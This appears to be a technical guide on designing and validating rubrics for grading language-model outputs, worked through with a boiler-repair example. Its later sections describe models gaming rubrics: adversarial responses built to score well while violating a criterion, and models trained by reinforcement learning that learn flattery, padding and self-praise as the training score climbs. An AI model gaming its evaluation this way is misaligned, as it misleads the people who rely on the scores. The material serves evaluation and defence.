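In one task, the model drafts an improvement plan for an engineer who has already sued a former employer. If even one goal depends on colleagues' cooperation, he can argue in court that they refused to cooperate. That makes the plan fail even if the other four goals are sound, so Maloo gives no partial credit. Responses that scored 0 still met about half of the other criteria, so a weighted sum would have given them about half credit for good work on the wrong problem.

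One wrong verdict on a gate can fail a good output, as with the strict grounding score for whole summaries. A judge that wrongly fails 5% of the criteria a response meets would pass only 77% (0.95⁵) of the responses that meet all five mandatory criteria. A company should therefore have few gates, and each should be a criterion that a program or a careful rater can grade reliably.

A cap is milder. In Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the score for a programming task combines three kinds of rule:

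- Weighted criteria earn partial credit.
- If the change fails a "blocker", its score can't exceed a cap, for example 0.60.
- If it fails a gate, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, it scores 0.

The researchers kept partial credit because the four weakest models fully solved only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so pass-or-fail grades would have put them within three points of each other. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and one was clearly ahead. A score cap has no effect on an output that scores below it, so it keeps bad outputs from scoring high but doesn't separate a dangerous output from a mediocre one.

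Small details of such rules can matter. According to *PPT-Eval* (2026), the benchmark Mind2Web 2 gives 0 if any critical check fails and otherwise averages the non-critical checks. A response that passes every critical check but fails all the others therefore also gets 0. *PPT-Eval* limits the loss from non-critical failures to 30%.

The company could also set a minimum for every criterion, or rank outputs by the most important criterion and use the next one only to break ties. The table shows the verdict under each rule for the polished output with the wrong decision and the clumsy one with the right decision.

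| Rule | Polished, wrong decision | Clumsy, right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 75% | 70% |
| Gates on decision and policy | 0 | 70% |
| Cap of 60% if decision or policy fails | 60% | 70% |
| Minimum of 0.6 on every criterion | Fail | Fail |
| Decision first, then policy, then the rest | Second | First |

If every criterion has the same minimum score, a cheerful greeting counts as seriously as a missed gas leak. Separate minimums are more sensible, such as 0.3 for tone and 1 for the decision. A gate is a criterion with a minimum of 1.

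Ranking by the most important criterion needs no weights, but a trivial difference can determine the result. A prompt that catches 96.1% of hazards beats one that catches 96.0% and writes far better summaries. Treating small differences as ties helps, but it can make the ranking circular. Prompt B may tie with A on hazards and beat it on summaries, and C may do the same against B, yet A may still beat C because their difference on hazards is too large to count as a tie.

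### The boiler output with two gates

The company uses the decision and policy criteria as gates. The refund rule is the only policy rule that applies. The scores for grounding, completeness, relevance and tone come from the earlier grading, and the tone score is the share of the four tone features that the reply passes.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy (gate) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
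| Policy compliance (gate) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grounding | 4 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Completeness, weighted | 4 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| Relevance | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Tone | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The weighted sum is 7.57/20, or 38%. With the gates, the output scores 0.

Suppose an engineer then fixes the decision and removes the promise of a refund, but changes nothing else. The output now passes both gates and scores 16.57/20, or 83%, even though its summary still omits the child's headaches and gives an invented cause, a loose seal. The company should add a third gate, "The summary contains every critical fact", to catch the missing headaches. A cap for important grounding errors is a better fit for the invented seal, because a gate on every ungrounded claim would also fail a summary that gets the customer's nine years wrong.

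### Checking the weights

People usually set weights by judgement, often without giving a reason. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for not explaining why one item is worth more than another. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers two checks that don't require model outputs.

The first is the content validity ratio, which Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each of $N$ experts votes on whether a criterion is essential. If $n_e$ of them vote yes,

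$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if everyone votes yes, 0 if the panel splits evenly and −1 if nobody does. Suppose five people at the boiler company vote (the votes are invented):

| Criterion | Essential votes, of 5 | CVR | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 5 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Completeness | 5 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Grounding | 4 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Policy compliance | 4 | 0.6 | 4 |
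| Relevance | 2 | −0.2 | 2 |
| Tone | 1 | −0.6 | 1 |

The weights follow the votes closely. The four criteria with a positive ratio account for 17 of the 20 points.

The second check, failure score retention (FSR), is the most that an output can still score after failing one core criterion. When all weights are positive,

$$\text{FSR} = 1 - \frac{\text{smallest weight of a core criterion}}{\text{total weight}} = 1 - \frac{4}{20} = 0.80$$

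If the company relied on the weighted sum alone, it would need a pass mark above 80% to be sure of rejecting every output that completely fails a core criterion. At exactly 80%, an output whose only fault was a forbidden promise would pass.

Aich and colleagues applied these checks to 60 rubrics written by experts, half for professional tasks and half for command-line work. The average FSR was 0.95, so a response could typically fail an essential criterion and still score 95%. Length alone can cause this, since any rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria has an FSR of 0.95. The researchers didn't study gates, which would remove the problem.

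They also compared the order of the weights with the order of the votes. In 12 rubrics, every criterion had the same ratio, so there was no order to compare. In 10 of the other 48, the correlation was negative, meaning the rubric tended to put more weight on less essential criteria.

However, the panel consisted of five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5, so the result shows that human experts' weights conflict with a model's output about what is essential, and the experts may be right. Chance could also explain some of the ten, because a rank correlation over a dozen criteria can easily be off by 0.3. The boiler company can avoid relying on simulated experts by asking its own staff.

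Staff may find it easier to compare two criteria than to assign numbers. Yang and colleagues had a model choose the more important criterion in each pair, then choose again with the order reversed. If the two answers agreed, the target ratio of the winner's weight to the loser's was a fixed number. Otherwise it was 1. A standard calculation (the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios) then finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons. With a fixed ratio of 2, if the decision beats grounding and tone, and grounding beats tone, the weights are 0.49 for the decision, 0.31 for grounding and 0.20 for tone.

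On six sets of paired answers, these weights identified the better answer more often than equal weights did. The largest gain was from 72.0% to 76.2%, and the smallest was from 80.5% to 81.8%. The researchers chose the multiple separately for each set, which may overstate the gains. The method also limits how much the weights can differ. With a multiple of 2, no criterion can weigh more than four times as much as another, so tone still gets a fifth of the total weight in the example.

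*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found even less to gain from changing how scores are combined. With the criteria and judgements held fixed, accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 73.2% under one judge and between 71.3% and 73.3% under another. The simplest scheme tested already rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, so the two studies don't conflict. Rough weights may help a little, but refining them hardly helps at all. However, both studies compare two answers, and the better answer usually passes more criteria of every kind. Weights matter more when judging whether a single output is safe to use.

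### When the judge is unsure

A model judge usually answers yes or no without indicating how sure it is. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example in which this missing information decides the result. A nervous person asks for help with an interview and gets one warm reply and one curt one. The judge credits the curt reply with an empathetic tone, and that reply wins by four criteria to three.

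Their remedy gives less weight to judgements that the judge makes inconsistently:

1. The judge grades each criterion six times, using six wordings of the same instruction. The majority decides the grade.
2. The distance between the share of yes votes and the grade measures the doubt. Five yes votes out of six give a distance of 1/6.
3. The researchers ran the same procedure on about 2,000 judgements with known correct answers, measuring the distance between the vote share and the correct answer.
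4. The weight is the share of those distances that are at least as large as the new one, counting the new one too. If 400 of 1,999 are, the weight is 401/2,000, or 0.20.

This approach applies conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to calibrate uncertainty. It guarantees that a correct judgement will rarely get a low weight, as long as the new cases resemble the calibration cases. Compared with equal weights, it raised accuracy by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points across all 15 combinations of three judges and five benchmarks.

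The guarantee doesn't cover wrong judgements. A unanimous vote always gets a weight of 1, so a judge that makes the same mistake six times keeps its full influence. The method also weights criteria by certainty instead of importance, and a company that multiplied the two could get a dangerous result. Suppose a reply vaguely promises a refund, and the judge fails it on policy by five votes to one but passes it unanimously on everything else. With a certainty of 0.20, the policy weight falls from 4 to 0.8. The output's score then rises from 16/20 (80%) to 16/16.8 (95%) because the judge had some doubt about its only fault. For a gate, it is better to send an output with a split vote to a person.

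### Setting a release threshold

Even good verdicts on single outputs can produce a misleading average. Suppose all 1,000 outputs from prompt A score 90%, while 990 of prompt B's 1,000 outputs score 95% and the other ten score 0 because they miss a hazard and fail the gate. Prompt B looks better because its average is 94%. The company should count gate failures separately and set a limit on their rate.

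A sample can only put an upper bound on that rate. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 100 cases, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 when a trial reports no cases of a side effect.

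When every case passes, the usual formula for a confidence interval gives an interval of zero width, because it estimates uncertainty from the variation in the sample and there is none. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against the bootstrap, which resamples the observed cases and so produces only passes when every observed case passed.

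The table shows how many cases the company needs to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, no failures | Cases needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

As with the compliance rate for the fumes rule, only cases where the failure could happen count. To rule out a miss rate of 1%, the company needs about 300 threads that report hazards. If one thread in 20 reports a hazard, it would have to collect about 6,000 ordinary threads to find that many. It will probably have to write many of the 300 itself, and the bound then applies to real threads only to the extent that the invented ones resemble them.

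A strict rule also rejects good models. A model that misses one hazard in 500 has only a 55% chance of passing all 299 cases. If the company tests 473 cases and allows one failure, the model's chance of passing rises to 76%, and the rule still gives the same protection against a 1% miss rate. The company has to choose between these rules before testing, or it will be tempted to add cases after the first failure until the result looks acceptable.

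Grading more replies doesn't remove a judge's bias. Suppose a judge passes 95% of 1,000 replies. People also grade 100 of these replies and pass 90, while the judge passes 95 of the same 100. The simplest version of the correction that Arawjo recommends subtracts this 5-point difference from the judge's 95%, which gives 90%. The corrected figure needs a wider interval because the estimate of the bias comes from only 100 replies.

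### One score or a profile

A profile reports each criterion separately and gives no total. The case for it is the same as the case against holistic grades, that different failures can produce the same total. On *KWBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 22.6%, which could describe a model that does everything badly. In fact it passed the gate on 27.9% of tasks and averaged 82.6% on those. Other models' averages on the tasks they passed were similar, between 71.7% and 84.1%, so the models differed mainly in how often they recognised the problem. (Maloo reports each model's best run of three.)

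Totals from different benchmarks also look more comparable than they are. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports five medical benchmarks on a scale of 0 to 100. Two of them give partial credit, while PhysicianBench counts a case only if the model passes every checkpoint. A score of 60 could therefore mean that a model completes 60% of each case or that it fully completes 60% of the cases.

A manager choosing between two prompts, with six scores for each, will weigh the scores somehow. Combining them with a formula at least makes the weights visible and keeps them the same from month to month. With only separate scores, people can decide which criterion matters after seeing which one their favourite prompt won. Training a model on a rubric usually requires a single number too, but the model can then make up for a serious fault with easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) responds by adding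 conditions, such as delaying urgent care, that cancel all the credit for one dimension of quality. The dimension scores are still added together, so a model can make up for a low score on one with a high score on another.

For the boiler company, the gates should decide whether a version of the model is fit for release, and the weighted score should only rank the versions that pass. The company should report the profile alongside both, with counts as well as percentages. A manager can see how much testing supports the claim from "missed 0 of 299 hazards" but not from "100%".

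## How to test whether the criteria measure quality

A criterion is reliable if an output gets the same grade no matter who grades it or when. It is valid if the grade reflects what matters, which here is whether the dispatcher and the customer can safely act on the output. A criterion that requires every boiler summary to have at least 30 words is reliable, because anyone can count words, but it has almost no validity.

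Poor reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and anything else can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability:

$$|r| \le \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

A score with a reliability of 0.36 can therefore correlate at most 0.6 with the safety of an output. A highly reliable score, such as the word count, can still fail to measure safety, so a company has to test separately whether a score is reliable and whether it measures safety.

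### A full validation: PDSQI-9

PDSQI-9 is a nine-item instrument for grading language models' summaries of patient records. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how a team based mainly at the University of Wisconsin adapted it from an older instrument for clinicians' notes.

A panel of nine people, including three physicians, two software developers and two data scientists, chose the items over three rounds. They first dropped two old items that overlapped with others and added two new ones, on citations and stigmatising language. Next they wrote definitions and scales, mostly from 1 to 5. Finally, three senior physicians tried out the instrument, and the panel revised it until all three accepted the wording. This process supports content validity, which is whether the items cover what matters. But those three physicians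 also sat on the panel, so nobody from outside checked the list for gaps.

To get summaries of varying quality, the researchers had three models summarise the records of 200 patients, and many of the prompts told the models to omit or invent facts. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations, at about ten minutes each. (The paper refers to 779 summaries, but the models wrote only 200.)

The paper reports two overall measures of agreement, an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.867 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575. They differ mainly because this version of the ICC describes the average score of several physicians, while alpha describes individual scores. A standard formula converts the reliability of an average of $k$ raters, $r_k$, into that of one rater. The paper's table of items covers five raters, so

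$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k} = \frac{0.867}{5 - 4 \times 0.867} = 0.57$$

which is almost the same as alpha. A hospital that averages five physicians' scores gets a reliable measurement, but one that asks a single physician doesn't.

| Item | ICC, average of five physicians | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.663 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.421 |
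| Organized | 0.792 | 0.400 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.394 |
| Useful | 0.751 | 0.348 |
| Synthesized | 0.611 | 0.308 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.146 |

The ninth item, stigmatising language, has a yes-or-no answer, and the physicians all gave the same answer for 87% of the summaries. Of the other eight items, only Cited has an alpha above the usual minimum of 0.667. Alpha, like kappa, can be low when grades hardly vary, and nearly every summary was readable, so the low figure for Comprehensible doesn't prove that its definition is vague. Scores for Accurate also bunched near the top.

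The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. They found four groups, which account for 58% of the variation in scores. The largest consists of Cited, Organized, Succinct and Useful, and accounts for 23%. Comprehensible, Accurate and Thorough each dominate a separate group, with 13%, 12% and 10%. (The paper's text gives 39%, 22%, 21% and 18%, but these are shares of the 58%.) A summary's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of its thoroughness, which is a good reason to grade grounding and completeness separately.

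The Synthesized criterion, which concerns whether a summary reflects an understanding of the patient's condition, didn't fit any group. The physicians were unanimous only 8.5% of the time about whether the notes gave the model anything to synthesise. The paper calls the analysis confirmatory, meaning that it tests groups chosen in advance, but the printed output comes from an exploratory analysis, which finds whatever groups the data contain, so another set of summaries might produce different groups.

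The last test compared the best summaries with the worst, and the instrument distinguished them (p < 0.001). This was an easy test, because GPT-4o wrote the best ones with good instructions, and weaker models wrote the worst ones with instructions to make mistakes. It doesn't show whether a doctor using PDSQI-9 would notice one missing allergy in an otherwise excellent summary. The strongest evidence of validity would be that doctors make better decisions from summaries with higher scores, but the study didn't test this.

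### Where expert disagreement comes from

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tested two common explanations for why experts disagree about a grade, a harsh grader and a vague criterion. They used 60,896 pass-or-fail judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases that each pair one response with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

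Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in grades, but they accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case.

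Missing information was one identifiable cause. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, relative to none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

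Surprisingly, physicians did not disagree more when medicine had no clear answer. They may have agreed that a response should admit the uncertainty, but disagreed about what to assume when a patient's age or symptoms weren't given.

Even so, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest could be because individual physicians grade inconsistently, but nobody graded the same case twice, so there is no way to tell how much. About 94% of the cases had only two graders, so when they disagreed, one may have held an unusual opinion or physicians in general may have been evenly split. The data cover just 34 criteria, which physicians had already agreed on, so vague wording could matter much more in a company's first draft of its criteria.

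The boiler company should therefore check what information its raters lacked before it rewrites a disputed criterion. If the thread has no date, one rater may assume that "since Tuesday" means since yesterday, and another that it means for the past six days. Adding the date could settle the dispute without changing the criterion.

### When model judges agree with each other

Model judges are much cheaper than experts, so a team might try to improve a rubric by revising it until several judges agree. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested this approach in October 2026 with five judges from three companies. The researchers split each rubric into clauses and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses, using the judges' explanations but no human grades. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

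The table shows the results for SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts graded. Agreement with experts is Kendall's τ for the average of the five judges.

| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with each other but did not detectably change their agreement with experts. On medical answers and dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance. The medical test was weak because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of its items.

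This is probably because the judges' disagreement doesn't show which reading the experts intended. Suppose half the judges think "The reply acknowledges the problem" refers to the broken boiler, and half think it refers to the fumes and the headaches. A model could rewrite the criterion as "The reply mentions the boiler", and every judge would then agree on a reading the company never intended. The researchers suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human grades or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

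They also found a simpler problem with negative wording. One criterion requires that a response *not* ask follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it asked some, but then marked the criterion as met. A company can test for this by giving the judge one obvious pass and one obvious fail for each negative criterion.

Agreement between model judges was much more informative in a finance benchmark, *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Three model judges and three experienced financial analysts gave yes-or-no grades to 4,052 items, each pairing a report with a criterion. The judges were unanimous on 3,436 items, and the analysts were also unanimous on 2,867 of those (83.4%). On those 2,867 items, the two groups gave the same grade 98.67% of the time.

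The 98.67% excludes every item on which the analysts disagreed, so it reflects the easier cases. The analysts were unanimous on 77% of all items, and that rose to only 83% when the judges were unanimous. Disagreement among the judges was a stronger signal, because the analysts were then unanimous on just 40% of items.

Both studies can be right, partly because they used agreement differently. Luan and colleagues used it to keep or discard criteria, without changing what any criterion meant. *Agreement Without Alignment* used it to choose clauses for rewriting, which can change their meaning.

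The type of criterion probably matters too. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows average correlations between pairs of graders.

| What they graded | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met the requirements of the task | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
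| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the task requirements, which graders could check, judges' agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other. On the other two criteria, which the researchers classify as subjective, it was only 58% and 66% as high, although the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did. When the text determines the answer, judges can agree because they have all found it, but on matters of taste they may agree because they share preferences that people don't. Many of the finance criteria were probably checkable, while SummEval uses 5-point scales for qualities such as coherence.

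Selecting criteria by agreement can also remove important ones. The finance researchers started with 14,450 criteria and kept the 3,687 on which the judges agreed for all ten reports. They then dropped 1,087 on which every report got the same grade, nearly always a pass. They call the remaining 2,600 "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not proven correct. The same procedure could remove "The reply does not suggest that anyone is safe unless someone qualified has checked" from the boiler rubric because judges find it hard to apply, even though a customer's life might depend on it.

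### Which people the judge should agree with

An LLM judge can agree poorly with people because the human scores are unreliable. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges graded how comprehensive legal analyses were. They agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for three human annotators, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.16 to 0.33. If one annotator's reliability is 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. The study therefore shows that the judges can't replace these annotators, but not that the judges' grades were wrong.

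Two reliable groups of people can also want different things. SummEval has grades from three experts and five crowd workers for the same 1,600 summaries. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. Both groups' average scores were reliable, and the experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore means little unless it specifies which humans. The boiler company should compare its judge with the gas engineer on hazards, dispatchers on usefulness, and customers on how formal a reply should be.

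### RIFT: nine faults in a rubric

Agreement statistics can show that a rubric has a fault, but not what the fault is. Aich and colleagues developed a list of common faults, called RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy), from experts' comments on 85 rubrics. The first three faults in the table reduce reliability, and the rest reduce validity.

| Fault | Meaning | Example from a bad boiler rubric |
|---|---|---|
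| Subjective language | A vague term with no definition or example | "The reply is appropriate." |
| Ungrounded verification | A fact to check, but nothing to check it against | "The service date is correct", with no service record |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements under one grade | "The summary is accurate and complete." |
| Missing criteria | Nothing covers something the task requires | No criterion mentions symptoms |
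| Rigid | Stricter than the task requires | "The reply begins with 'We are sorry'." |
| Redundant criteria | Two criteria grade the same thing | "Mentions the fumes" and "Reports the smell" |
| Hackability | An output can score well through superficial features | "The reply has at least five safety tips." |
| Misaligned | Grades the wrong goal | "The reply persuades the customer to renew her contract." |
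| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points can make up for a central failure | Tone is worth 5 points and the decision 1 |

To test whether these faults could be identified from numerical signals, the researchers planted them in 60 rubrics that experts had written. The main test covered every fault except miscalibrated weighting. The researchers applied each fault separately to half of each rubric's criteria, which produced 480 faulty rubrics. They then calculated 17 signals, such as how many simulated experts considered a criterion essential and how much the criteria overlapped. A simple statistical classifier identified the planted fault from changes in these signals 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which read each rubric and named the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time.

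The comparison favours the classifier, which had learned from other rubrics with known faults and used the difference between each faulty rubric and its clean original. Claude saw only one version and could also answer "none", since its test included the 60 clean rubrics. A company checking its first draft has no clean original, so it shouldn't expect 75% accuracy from the classifier's method. Even so, Claude recognised only 18% of the clean rubrics as clean, and it never identified ungrounded verification in 60 attempts.

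The experiment also showed that a quality signal can improve when a rubric gets worse. Merging separate criteria into bundles raised the average relevance of the criteria, because each bundle covered more of the task. Anyone choosing between rubrics by that average would favour bundles.

The number of faults found in real rubrics depends heavily on which model is used to find them. Dixit and Hosseini used five models to apply an earlier version of RIFT to HealthBench Professional. That version includes the fault "low signal", which means that a rubric gives good and bad answers similar scores.

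| Fault | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-atomic (share of criteria) | 11.4% | 29.6% |
| Hackable (share of rubrics) | 1.6% | 41.9% |
| Low signal (share of rubrics) | 12.4% | 89.7% |

Models also disagreed about which criteria or rubrics had each fault (average kappas of 0.08 to 0.30), although they agreed much more when they used the criteria to grade answers (kappas of 0.74 to 0.88). One model flagged only 96 of 372 criteria that asked for "at least one" or "all" of a list. A text search would have found all 372, and a person could then have decided whether each one combined several requirements on purpose. RIFT is therefore more useful as a checklist for people writing a rubric than as a way to count its faults automatically.

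### Outputs that pass without being good

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) measures the hackability of criteria by attacking them. One model reads a criterion and writes a response intended to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scores the response from 0 to 10. Another model, which doesn't see the score, checks whether the response violates the purpose. The attack succeeds if the response scores at least 7 and the model checking for a violation confirms one.

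A judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers might give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day period for returning electronics when the shop allows 30 days. The criterion doesn't include checking the reply against the shop's policy.

The researchers tested criteria that their method derived from people's preferences, along with criteria from earlier methods. They also edited their own criteria, for instance by specifying when a criterion applies, what it should not reward, or when to cap the score.

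| Source of the criteria | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% |
| *PReMISE*, before editing | 0.531 | 46.4% |
| *PReMISE*, after editing | 0.519 | 36.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% |

AgentEval and Inverse CAI had similar agreement but very different rates of successful attacks, and the criteria with the lowest agreement were the hardest to exploit. Agreement is therefore a poor guide to how easily criteria can be exploited. Editing helped and reduced agreement only slightly, but more than a third of attacks still succeeded. These rates are rough because human reviewers agreed with only 72.7% of the violations that the checking model had confirmed, and a better attacker might have found exploits that this one missed.

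### What happens when a model trains on the criteria

A rubric's weaknesses can matter even if nobody exploits them deliberately. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge passes some bad answers, the model can learn to write more of them.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured reward hacking in medicine and science. The researchers trained a small model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they measured how often three leading models all rejected criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met.

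| Subject | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Stronger judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate test, peaked partway through training and then fell by a quarter of what it had gained. The training score kept rising, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the drop.

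Judges wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally common. They accepted an answer that met only some parts of a multi-part requirement, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. In the boiler rubric, a judge might accept "please take care" as an instruction to leave the house. The mix of mistakes was similar for both judges, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

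A better judge solved only part of the problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so the model could score higher by including more. The study didn't prove that this caused the decline, but a boiler rubric with seven criteria beginning "The summary mentions" and none about invented claims would create the same incentive.

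The trained models were small and date from 2024, but later work describes the same problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that an independent quality score rose and then fell while the training score kept improving. To counter this, it randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model can't rely on one fixed template. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the tricks that models learn. It plants biases in judges to study how such tricks develop.

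Even if the boiler company never trains a model, it does something similar when it repeatedly edits the prompt and keeps the version that scores highest. It should therefore have the gas engineer grade a small sample of outputs each month without the rubric, and never use those grades to choose a prompt. If the rubric score rises and the engineer's grades don't, the edits are probably raising the score without improving the outputs.

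### A test for the boiler rubric

The company can test its rubric in about a week with two raters, the gas engineer and someone who didn't help to write it.

1. **Collect new outputs.** Take 100 outputs from threads that nobody used to write the rubric, including at least 30 threads that report a hazard.
2. **Measure reliability.** Have both raters grade every output separately, then regrade 20 of them a few days later. Report kappa and the pass rate for each criterion.
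3. **Settle disputes.** Check whether the raters lacked information. If they didn't, ask whoever is responsible for the rule what it means, and reword the criterion.
4. **Compare the verdicts with an expert's.** The engineer reads each thread and output without the rubric and decides whether the output is safe to use. Suppose the engineer rejects 18 outputs and the rubric fails 15 of those. The other three may reveal a missing criterion.
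5. **Plant faults.** Make copies of good outputs, change one thing in each, and check that only the right criterion fails.
6. **Try to cheat.** Give the person who didn't write the rubric an hour to write bad outputs that pass it.
7. **Test the model judge.** Compare its grades with the raters' for each criterion, and include the planted faults and the attempts to cheat.

The planted faults for step 5 could include these:

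| Change to a good output | Criterion that should fail |
|---|---|
| Remove the headaches from the summary | Completeness |
| Add that the technician left a seal loose | Grounding |
| Add "We will refund your £120" to the reply | Policy compliance |
| Open the reply with "Lovely to hear from you" | Tone |
| Change "escalate" to "routine" | Decision accuracy |
| Reword the summary without changing its meaning | None |

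The test in the last row checks whether the rubric penalises harmless differences in wording. For the headaches, the company should make at least 30 copies from different threads, each with one critical symptom removed. Even if the graders catch all 30 omissions, they could still miss up to about 10% of such omissions. If the company rewords a criterion because of these results, it should repeat the test on new outputs.
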